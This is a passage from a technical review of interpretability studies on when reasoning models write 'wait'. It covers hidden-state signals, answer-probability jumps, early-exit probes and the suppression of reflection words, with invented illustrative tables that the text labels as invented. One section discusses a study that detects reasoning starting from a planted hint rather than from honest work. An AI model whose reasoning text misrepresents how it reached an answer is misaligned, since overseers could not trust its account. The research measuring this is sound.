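Prompting a model to check its own reasoning can also change its answer. Li and colleagues added a sentence beginning "Wait, let me verify each step" to finished reasoning on 40 questions per benchmark, then let the model continue. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 65% on PrOntoQA, a task where they think the model has already committed strongly to its answer. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 10% to 62.5%. Guessing would score 25% on that test, so many of the original answers were probably missing or unreadable, and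 part of the gain may come from the model stating an answer where it hadn't before.

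## Hidden states and answer probability around the word "wait"

Li and colleagues inserted the "Wait" themselves. When a model writes the word unprompted, its hidden states have made it likely, perhaps because they reflect doubt about the answer. But the model may also have learned to check its work at certain points, such as after every finished calculation, regardless of whether the answer is in doubt. Some researchers have looked for the signal that precedes "wait", and others have tracked the answer's probability before and after it.

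### The token before "wait"

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, compared hidden states that lead to "wait" with matched states that don't. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the pretrained model it was built on, with problems from MATH-500. The first set contains the state at the token right before each "wait". That token is often a full stop, a closing bracket or "But". The second set contains states at other occurrences of these tokens, where no reflection followed within 100 tokens.

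Zhu and colleagues plotted the states from layer 15 of 28 on a two-dimensional map that places similar vectors close together. The two sets separate clearly in both models, even though the pretrained model rarely reflects on its own. The map doesn't show how accurately a classifier would label new traces. The matching controls for the token but not for where it falls in the reasoning. If "wait" mostly follows a finished answer, the map may be separating full stops after answers from full stops in the middle of a calculation. Comparing only full stops that follow an intermediate answer would rule this out.

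One of their example traces, which converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, shows why the separation is weak evidence about the answer. The model divides 3 by 0, writes "Wait, division by zero?" and changes its approach. After it reaches (3, π/2), it writes "Wait a minute" and pictures the point, then writes "But wait" and tries another method, which gives the same answer. The first "wait" comes before the model has an answer and the others come after, but the states before all of them belong to the same set. A direction that separates this set from the rest can therefore predict a "wait" without distinguishing between the two kinds. Zhu and colleagues report that pushing states along such a direction improved accuracy by up to 12%, so the direction does affect reasoning. This doesn't show that the answer was in doubt at the points where the model would normally write "wait".

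### Features that raise or lower the probability of "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, broke the signal into smaller parts. They trained a crosscoder, a network that describes the hidden states of two related models as sums of directions from a shared dictionary. The models were R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, and the dictionary had 32,768 directions, called features. For each feature, they estimated

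effect = P("wait") − P("wait" with the feature set to zero)

at the last token before "wait". They then studied the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

The features that raise the probability of "wait" are mostly active during backtracking and self-checking. Those that lower it are more varied. Some are active when the model is finishing, for example on the full stop that ends the reasoning, but others are active when it expresses uncertainty or returns to an earlier step. A low probability of "wait" doesn't mean the model has settled on an answer, because it may be about to reconsider with different wording.

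To see what the features do, Troitskii and colleagues steered the model with each one on a single problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. Without steering, the model writes "Wait", considers whether a solution without 2 is possible, and returns to the 19 and 79 it had already found. Steering with some features made it go back to its first approach, repeat "I don't know" or bring up irrelevant facts. Another feature made it conclude when steered in one direction and look for other possibilities when steered in the opposite direction. Many of the features that make "wait" more likely produced only strings of "wait wait wait" when strengthened.

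They also tested four features on 100 MATH-500 problems where the model's original trace contained "wait". They steered only the first 100 tokens, because steering the whole trace degraded the text.

| Feature | Effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | | 81% | |
| 188 | Lowers it | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | Lowers it | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | Lowers it | 79% | +21% |
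| 31748 | Raises it | 61% | +45% |

The 20-point drop for feature 31748 is too large to be noise, but it might come from damage to the text rather than from harmful second-guessing. Steering equally hard in random directions would help distinguish the two. Accuracy for the other features was stable, but it would also have been stable if steering had corrected five answers and made five others wrong. A count of changed answers would be more useful than accuracy.

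### Contrast words in lower layers

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, applied the logit lens across layers at the token just before "Wait". They examined 535 such positions in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 1,553 in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 200 grade-school word problems. Words of contrast ("but", "however") and conclusion ("so", "therefore") became prominent a few layers before "Wait" did. In still lower layers, they found a difference between prompts that asked for detailed reasoning and prompts that asked for concise reasoning.

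| Layer at which | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| The two kinds of prompt become separable | 8 | 11 |
| Words such as "detailed" and "concise" stand out in the difference | 15 | 22 |
| Contrast and conclusion words become prominent | 18 | 23 |
| "Wait" enters the 20 most likely words | 21 | 26 |

Du and colleagues interpret this as a causal chain in which the lower layers set how much the model thinks, contrast words then compete with conclusion words, and the result determines how likely "Wait" is. Their evidence is that adding "Be detailed" to the prompt, or steering the lower layers in the corresponding direction, shifted probability from conclusion words to contrast words and made reflection words more likely. Adding "Be concise" or steering the other way did the opposite.

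This is good evidence that the lower layers influence whether the model writes "Wait". It is weaker evidence for the middle link, because a change in a low layer affects everything above it. Removing the contrast signal in the middle layers while leaving the lower ones alone would test whether "Wait" depends on that signal. "But" and "So" are also plausible ways to start the next sentence, so the logit lens may just be showing the model narrowing its candidate openings. Since every reading comes from a position where the model did write "Wait", it's unclear whether "but" is just as prominent before sentences that start with "So". Zhu and colleagues' matched positions would be a good comparison.

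Instructing a model to be detailed makes "Wait" more likely, even though the instruction contains nothing about the answer. This is the most relevant result for whether the answer is still open, because it means a model could write "Wait" as part of a thorough response without being uncertain about its answer.

### Rethinking before the jump, recalling after it

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports that confidence drops at reflection words such as "wait", to about 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's average on MATH-500 and 1.0 below on GSM8K, then recovers over about 50 tokens. This is the model's confidence in its next token, not in its answer, so the drop need not be a sign of doubt about the answer. At the start of a sentence, a model may split its probability among "So", "But" and "Wait" even if all three would lead to the same answer. The drop also has the same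 shape in correct and incorrect traces.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured the answer itself. They compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B: R1-32B, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B, fine-tuned on about 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They cut traces at successive points, prompted for an answer, and calculated the probability of the correct one digit by digit. For an answer of 70,

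P(70) = P(7) × P(0 given 7).

The probability often rose suddenly instead of gradually. To locate the jump, the researchers looked for the point where the average of the next four readings differed most from the average of the previous four. If the readings are 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, the averages before and after the midpoint are 0.10 and 0.90, so the jump there is 0.80.

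They call a "wait" before the jump a rethink and one after it a recall. They describe rethinks as attempts to revise or extend the reasoning, as in "Wait, but in this case", and recalls as checks on a solution the model has already reached, as in "Wait, but let me double-check".

Hwang and colleagues recorded the largest rise in the correct answer's probability over the 384 tokens after each rethink. In s1.1-32B, most rises were below 40 percentage points, and only 1.6% were close to 100. Rises of more than 80 points were about four times as common in R1-32B as in s1.1-32B. The researchers suggest that a model trained on little data learns to write "wait" without fully learning when to use it.

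### How much the labels settle in advance

The two roles partly follow from their definitions. Any "wait" that comes before the largest jump is defined as a rethink, so that jump can never follow a recall. Scalena and colleagues' epiphenomenal steps have the same hindsight problem. In the television problem, suppose the model reaches 24%, writes "Wait, let me double-check", gets 24% again and only later finds its mistake. That "wait" counts as a rethink even though it merely confirmed a wrong answer.

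A "wait" shortly before a jump also doesn't show that the two are connected. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* reports 5.8 reflection words per thousand tokens in correct MATH-500 traces, or an average of 2.2 in every 384 tokens. If these words were scattered at random, about nine in ten stretches of that length would contain at least one, so most jumps would closely follow a reflection word by chance. The rate may differ in Hwang and colleagues' models, but to show a connection they would still need a baseline, such as the rise in probability after sentences before the jump that open with "So".

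The comparison between the two models is more informative because both were measured the same way. Some of the fourfold difference may still come from the number of rethinks. Each trace has only one largest jump, so extra rethinks lower the share that precede it. The s1.1-32B traces contain about 1.5 times as many rethinks, which would explain a factor of about 1.5 and leave most of the difference unexplained.

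Tracking only the correct answer's probability also doesn't show whether a "wait" overturned an earlier answer. If (D) is correct and has a probability of 0.05 before the jump, the model might have no answer yet, or it might be 90% confident of (B). A "wait" can overturn an answer only in the second case. Scalena and colleagues' mid-guesses could distinguish the two cases because they record which wrong answer the model would give.

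Recalls are even harder to assess with this measure. Once the correct answer's probability is 0.95, it can hardly rise, so only a fall would show that a recheck had an effect. Hwang and colleagues report rises in probability after rethinks, but not how often a recall lowers the correct answer's probability or leads the model from a right answer to a wrong one. They say that their analysis is correlational and that establishing what individual "wait" tokens do would require intervening on them.

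### Peaks of information about the correct answer

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, report that hidden states associated with words like "wait" are unusually informative about the correct answer. They studied five R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B on problems from the MATH training set. At each token, they estimated the statistical dependence between the model's hidden state and the state it produces when it reads only the correct answer. A token counts as a peak if its value is far above the rest of the trace:

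value > Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁),

where a quarter of the trace's values lie below Q₁ and a quarter above Q₃. Peaks made up between 0.5% of tokens (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) and 4.8% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B).

When Qian and colleagues applied the output layer to the peak states, the most common words included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". In these states the model is about to write the word, which is the same position in the text that Zhu and colleagues studied. This could mean that the model has just gained information about the answer when it writes "wait".

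However, "So" and "Therefore" appear at peaks too, which suggests that peaks mark transitions in general rather than doubt. The analysis also seems to cover only the start of each trace. Traces average between 490 and 512 tokens for all six models, and exactly 512 for the largest, as would happen with a 512-token cutoff. If so, many late rechecks would be missing.

Qian and colleagues give a theoretical reason to care about peaks. They show that the more information the hidden states contain about the correct answer, the lower the bounds on the probability of error. One of these bounds is

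error ≤ ½ × (H − I₁ − I₂ − … − I_T),

where H is the initial uncertainty about the answer and each I is the information that one state adds to all the earlier ones. The peaks, though, are measured for each state separately. A peak that repeats what an earlier state already contained adds nothing to the sum. The bound also holds for the best possible predictor, and a model that doesn't use the information could do worse.

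Even if the peaks are real, they don't show whether the answer could still change. A state can be highly informative about (D) because the model is about to switch to (D) or because it settled on (D) long ago. Qian and colleagues found that preventing the model from writing these words lowered accuracy, but the blocked words also included words that don't start a recheck.

A stock phrase can also change the hidden states that follow it. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) had Qwen3-14B describe scenes from image captions, with thinking mode off. When they inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of the description, the hidden states became much more similar in structure to a vision model's representations of the images, before the text mentioned anything in the scene. The phrase and task differ from writing "wait" while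 reasoning, but the result raises the possibility that writing "wait" helps make a settled answer uncertain again. If so, readings taken before the word would not show this change.

### A null result for backward movement

In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that drops in a model's support for its eventual answer did not distinguish honest reasoning from reasoning that starts from a hint. They had expected a difference because, if honest reasoning involves real reconsideration, that support should sometimes fall before it recovers.

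They gave 50 GSM8K problems to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct twice, once normally and once with the correct answer added as a hint. They cut each trace every 30 tokens, forced the model to answer five times at each cut, and recorded the share of answers that matched the model's own final answer. They then divided each trace's curve of these shares into segments and measured what fraction of the trace fell in segments that sloped downwards.

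| Measure | AUROC | Median, honest | Median, hinted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the trace with backward movement | 0.520 | 0 | 0 |
| Point at which 4 of 5 answers first match | 0.878 | 73% of the trace | 3% of the trace |

The second row shows that the forced answers can reflect the hint, which was still in the prompt when the model had to answer. Shen and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is late commitment to an answer, not visible reversal.

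The test in the first row probably failed because almost no trace moved backward by this measure, so we can learn little from it about what reversals mean when they do occur. The honest trace had more backward movement than the hinted one in only 2 of the 50 pairs. If two honest traces had some backward movement and all the other traces had none, the AUROC would be 0.5 + ½ × 2/50 = 0.52, which is the reported value. The same calculation for the 40 pairs in which both answers were correct gives 0.525, which also matches.

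The analysis also provides little evidence about "wait", because it doesn't cover reflection words and the model is small and not trained to write long traces with frequent rechecking. Repeating the analysis on gpt-oss-20b and measuring backward movement after each "wait" would be a much better test of whether reconsideration shows up in the curve. That model's forced answers changed often on Datta and colleagues' numeric problems.

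### Whether the answer is open when "wait" comes

A hidden state can trigger "wait" even when the answer is not open to change. Models also write the word when they check an answer they go on to keep, as in the polar-coordinates trace, and they are more likely to write it when instructed to be detailed. The word and openness to change are probably somewhat connected, since inflection points were rarer in traces where Boppana and colleagues' probes stayed confident. But none of the experiments above measures both the signal for "wait" and the model's openness to another answer at the same token.

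To make the missing measurement, a researcher would force an answer at the token before each "wait" and at matched tokens not followed by one, then sample many continuations from each position that open with "Wait" and many that don't. Here are invented results for three positions where the forced answer is (B) with probability 0.9.

| Position | Answer changes after "Wait" | Answer changes otherwise |
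|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 38% |
| Third | 2% | 2% |

At the first position, the answer is open mainly if the model writes "Wait". At the second, it is open either way, so the word makes little difference. At the third, the answer is settled and a recheck would almost always confirm it. A single forced answer doesn't distinguish these positions. The next step would be to test whether the hidden state does, for example by checking whether Zhu and colleagues' direction predicts how often the answer changes among positions with the same forced-answer confidence.

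Parts of this already exist. Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to measure how much sentences expressing doubt affect the final answer, but they didn't relate the effect to the hidden state before each sentence. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) includes a probe, modelled on Zhang and colleagues', that reads the last token of the sentence containing the reflection word. By then the model has already written "wait", so separating the state that triggers the word from the effect of writing it would still require a reading from the token before it. The continuations without "Wait" would also have to exclude phrases such as "hold on", which can start the same recheck.

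## What accuracy is lost when reasoning stops at the decoded answer

Early exit is a test that takes less compute than resampling at every "wait". It stops the trace once a probe indicates that the answer is settled, and takes the answer at that point. If the later text doesn't affect the answer, stopping early shouldn't lower accuracy. But unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the later text has no effect, because it could correct some answers and spoil as many others.

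### The value of a check that usually confirms

Suppose a probe stops 100 traces, and 90 of the answers at that point are right. The invented record below shows what would have happened if the model had continued.

| | Right after the full trace | Wrong after the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right when stopped | 89 | 1 |
| Wrong when stopped | 4 | 6 |

The full traces get 93 right, so stopping costs three points:

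accuracy lost = answers repaired − answers spoiled = 4 − 1 = 3.

If the six answers that stay wrong also stay the same, the later text changes the answer in only 5 of 100 traces. Most of the rechecks would look pointless in hindsight, but rechecking removes nearly a third of the errors.

Whether the three extra correct answers justify the extra tokens depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the text after the stopping point averages 500 tokens, finishing all 100 traces takes 50,000 more tokens, or about 16,700 per extra correct answer. That may be too many for a trivia question but easily justified for a drug dose. Scalena and colleagues warn that cutting even a small share of traces too early may be unacceptable in medical, legal or safety-critical work.

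A three-point loss is also hard to detect with 100 traces. If further reasoning were equally likely to correct an answer or spoil one, five changed answers would split 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, 37.5% of the time.

### Accuracy and savings together

The main early-exit experiments differ in how they get the final answer. Zhang and colleagues stop the reasoning at the first intermediate answer that their correctness probe rates above a threshold, and keep that answer. Boppana and colleagues stop it when their attention probe's confidence in one option is high enough, and use the probe's prediction as the answer. Scalena and colleagues stop it when their probe has predicted "final-guess" a set number of times in a row, and then force the model to answer.

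In the table, "accuracy kept" is the accuracy with early exit divided by the accuracy with full traces.

| Model and questions | Stopping rule | Tokens saved | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH | Correctness score of 0.90 | 19% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH | Correctness score of 0.85 | 24% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 95% confidence | 68% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 95% confidence | 33% | 101% |
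| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 80% confidence | 50% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 95% confidence | 61% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 95% confidence | 26% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | One final-guess | 39% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | Five final-guesses in a row | 26% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b, ZebraLogic | Two final-guesses in a row | 6% | 89% |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, stopping early left accuracy unchanged only at the stricter threshold, which saved 19%. The 24% saving, which they describe as having no loss of performance, came with a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%, or two questions out of 500. These are net changes, so the later text could have altered many more answers.

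The savings reported for DeepSeek-R1 also vary. Boppana and colleagues report 80% for MMLU and 30% for GPQA-Diamond in their abstract, without naming a threshold. They report 68% and 50% in the main text, and 68% and 33% in the Goodfire summary. The GPQA-Diamond figures of 50% and 33% are compatible because the first comes from stopping at 80% confidence and the second from stopping at 95%. The abstract's 30% is close to the second. None of the stated thresholds produces the 80% saving on MMLU, which may come from a lower threshold that also loses more accuracy.

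Scalena and colleagues mention savings of up to 55% in their abstract but 35% in their conclusion. The 55% figure appears in their results on locating the boundary, where they don't report accuracy.

Reporting accuracy as a share of the baseline can make a loss look smaller than it is. If R1 normally got 90% of MMLU questions right, keeping 96.7% of that accuracy would leave it at 87%. Its errors would rise from 10 to 13 per 100 questions, an increase of almost a third. The apparent gain on GPQA-Diamond is about one question in a test set of 157.

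Accuracy depends as much on where a trace stops as on how much text is removed. When Zhang and colleagues lowered their threshold to 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of intermediate answers used about as many tokens but got only about 82.5%. Scalena and colleagues compared their probe with cuts at fixed points between 50% and 95% of the trace, and these cuts lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 80% to as low as 57%. The later part of a trace can therefore affect the answer, and the probes save tokens with little loss of accuracy because they find traces in which the rest is mostly unnecessary.

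### Losses that come from the probe

In Boppana and colleagues' experiment, the probe supplies the answer when reasoning stops early, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the probe's errors rather than from the missing reasoning. A wrong prediction counts as a loss even if R1 would have answered correctly at the same point. Forcing an answer from R1 at each exit would separate the two causes.

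Boppana and colleagues found that their probe was well calibrated, but stopping at the first reading above a threshold adds another source of error, because that reading may be a temporary peak, such as the one in the Python trace.

The accuracy losses that Scalena and colleagues report probably come mostly from stopping too early. Forced answers after the commitment boundary nearly always match the eventual answer, so a perfect boundary detector would lose almost no accuracy on traces that pass their filters. Their probe has to predict whether the trace has passed the boundary, and their results measure the accuracy lost when it is wrong. Waiting for five final-guess predictions instead of one reduced the loss from about nine percentage points to under two.

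The clearest loss was on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while token use fell by only 6%. Confident wrong intermediate answers are especially common on these puzzles, and Scalena and colleagues had trained the probe only on mathematics, so it may have misclassified some of these answers as final. The probe could also have stopped a few traces very early, which the average saving would not show. In either case, many of the stopped traces would have reached the right answer if they had continued.

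### Skipping the trace altogether

The early answer signal on knowledge questions can also be used to decide whether a model needs to reason at all. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, the conference version of their Tele-Lens study, let the model write five tokens of its trace and then measured how undecided the probe was between 20 possible answer tokens:

uncertainty = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₂₀ log p₂₀) / log 20.

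The result is 0 if the probe gives one answer all the probability and 1 if it spreads the probability evenly. If the result fell below a threshold at any of the five tokens, they switched off thinking mode and had the model answer directly. With a threshold of 0.1, a probability of 0.94 for one option and 0.02 for each of three others gives 0.098, just below the threshold.

Qwen3-32B reportedly skipped reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, its highest rate on any task. It skipped reasoning on 12.4% of MMLU questions, 1.2% of GPQA questions and no parity questions. The average over all tasks was 2.8%, and average accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points.

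That loss looks tiny partly because the model still reasoned on 97% of the questions. Dividing the loss by the share of questions where the model skipped reasoning gives a rough estimate of the loss on those questions.

| Model and threshold | Questions skipped | Accuracy lost, all questions | Accuracy lost, skipped questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.1 | 2.8% | 0.03 points | 1.1 points |
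| Qwen3-32B, 0.2 | 6.2% | 0.37 points | 6.0 points |
| 7B model trained on the tasks, 0.1 | 13.3% | 0.47 points | 3.5 points |
| 7B model trained on the tasks, 0.2 | 21.6% | 1.42 points | 6.6 points |

At the stricter threshold, Qwen3-32B loses about one correct answer per hundred questions on which its reasoning is cut short, a good result but one based on few questions. At the looser threshold, it loses about six. Any early-exit average that includes traces the rule never stopped understates this loss, because stopping early can't change the answers in those traces.

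Xu and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept because it needs a fixed set of possible answers. It also makes its decision before the model starts reasoning, so it can show that a whole trace was unnecessary, but not whether a recheck within a longer trace was unnecessary.

### Suppressing "wait"

Another way to test the rechecks is to stop the model from writing the words that introduce them, such as "wait" and "but". Scalena and colleagues found that these words open sentences about as often before the commitment boundary as after it, so blocking them interferes with the reasoning that leads to the answer as well as with later confirmation.

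Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) present their method, NoWait, in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They collected the words that most often marked reflection in QwQ-32B's traces, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "but". They lowered the score of every matching token so much that the model would almost never choose it. The table shows the effect on three mathematics contests, with the change in trace length in brackets.

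| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

Accuracy rose in five comparisons and fell in four. Most of the changes are small. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so a change of two percentage points over five runs is about three answers. Some of the gains may come from the length limit. Wang and colleagues counted a trace as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens without finishing, and shorter traces are less likely to reach that limit.

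The results are less favourable on images and video, where accuracy fell in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 7.25 points, and rose by 0.06 points in the tenth. The largest loss was for Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking on EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, where traces became 60% shorter and accuracy fell from 34.75% to 27.5%. Most of the losses are modest, but their consistency suggests that the method removed something useful. Qian and colleagues had also found lower accuracy when they blocked reflection words on mathematics problems.

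NoWait doesn't remove all rechecking, however. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejects an invalid solution to its equation without using any of the blocked words. Wang and colleagues argue that the method raises the threshold for reflection, so the model skips unnecessary checks and keeps the useful ones. That would explain the mathematics results, but a single example is weak evidence for it. The list of blocked words also includes ordinary ones such as "now", "other" and "any", so some of the effect may have nothing to do with rechecking. A researcher could test the explanation by counting rechecks, whatever their wording, in traces with and without NoWait and comparing how often they correct an error.

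### Three explanations for a small loss

A small loss of accuracy could mean that the later text is ineffective, that the model's checks work but there are few errors to find, or that the benchmark is so easy that the model barely needs to reason. These invented results for 100 questions all show a one-point loss from stopping early. They assume that continuing never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

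| Explanation | Right with no trace | Right when stopped | Right after the full trace | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle text | 40 | 80 | 81 | 1 of 20 |
| Working checks, few errors left | 40 | 98 | 99 | 1 of 2 |
| Easy benchmark | 97 | 98 | 99 | 1 of 2 |

The share of wrong early answers that the rest of the trace corrects shows whether the remaining reasoning is useful checking or text that doesn't affect the answer. The model's accuracy without a trace shows whether the benchmark is easy. If it is, a small loss from stopping early is weak evidence about harder questions, where more of the early answers may be wrong.

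Much of the saving on MMLU probably came from easy questions, since R1 would often give its eventual answer from the first step. That doesn't explain the results on harder questions. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's answers mostly developed during the trace, yet stopping at 95% confidence saved a third of the tokens with no apparent loss of accuracy. The AIME problems in the NoWait experiment weren't easy for the models either. When Wang and colleagues used a prompt intended to make the models skip their reasoning, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 67% to 40% for QwQ-32B and to 20% for Qwen3-32B.

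It is hard to tell whether the remaining reasoning is idle text or useful checking, partly because the stopping rules select traces whose answers are mostly right already. If Zhang and colleagues' probe is well calibrated at a threshold of 0.9, at most about 10% of the answers it stops on are wrong. Even if further checking fixed half of those errors, accuracy on the stopped traces would rise by no more than about five percentage points.

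Many of the self-verification steps examined in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* had almost no effect on the answer, which gives some support to the idle-text explanation. But a working check can also have little measurable effect if the answer was already right. Zhou and colleagues' small model usually recovered from inserted wrong answers, though inserted errors may be easier for a model to detect than its own.

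The early-exit researchers report only overall accuracy, but they could settle much of this with data they already have. They know each trace's answer at the stopping point and at the end of the full trace, so they could report repaired and spoiled answers separately, as in the first table of this section.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend to newer models. The newest model tested is Gemma 4, released in 2026. Scalena and colleagues' probe would skip 55% of a typical Gemma 4 trace on MATH-500, but they discuss accuracy in detail only for gpt-oss-20b. Outside researchers can't run such probes on the strongest closed models because they have no access to the hidden states.
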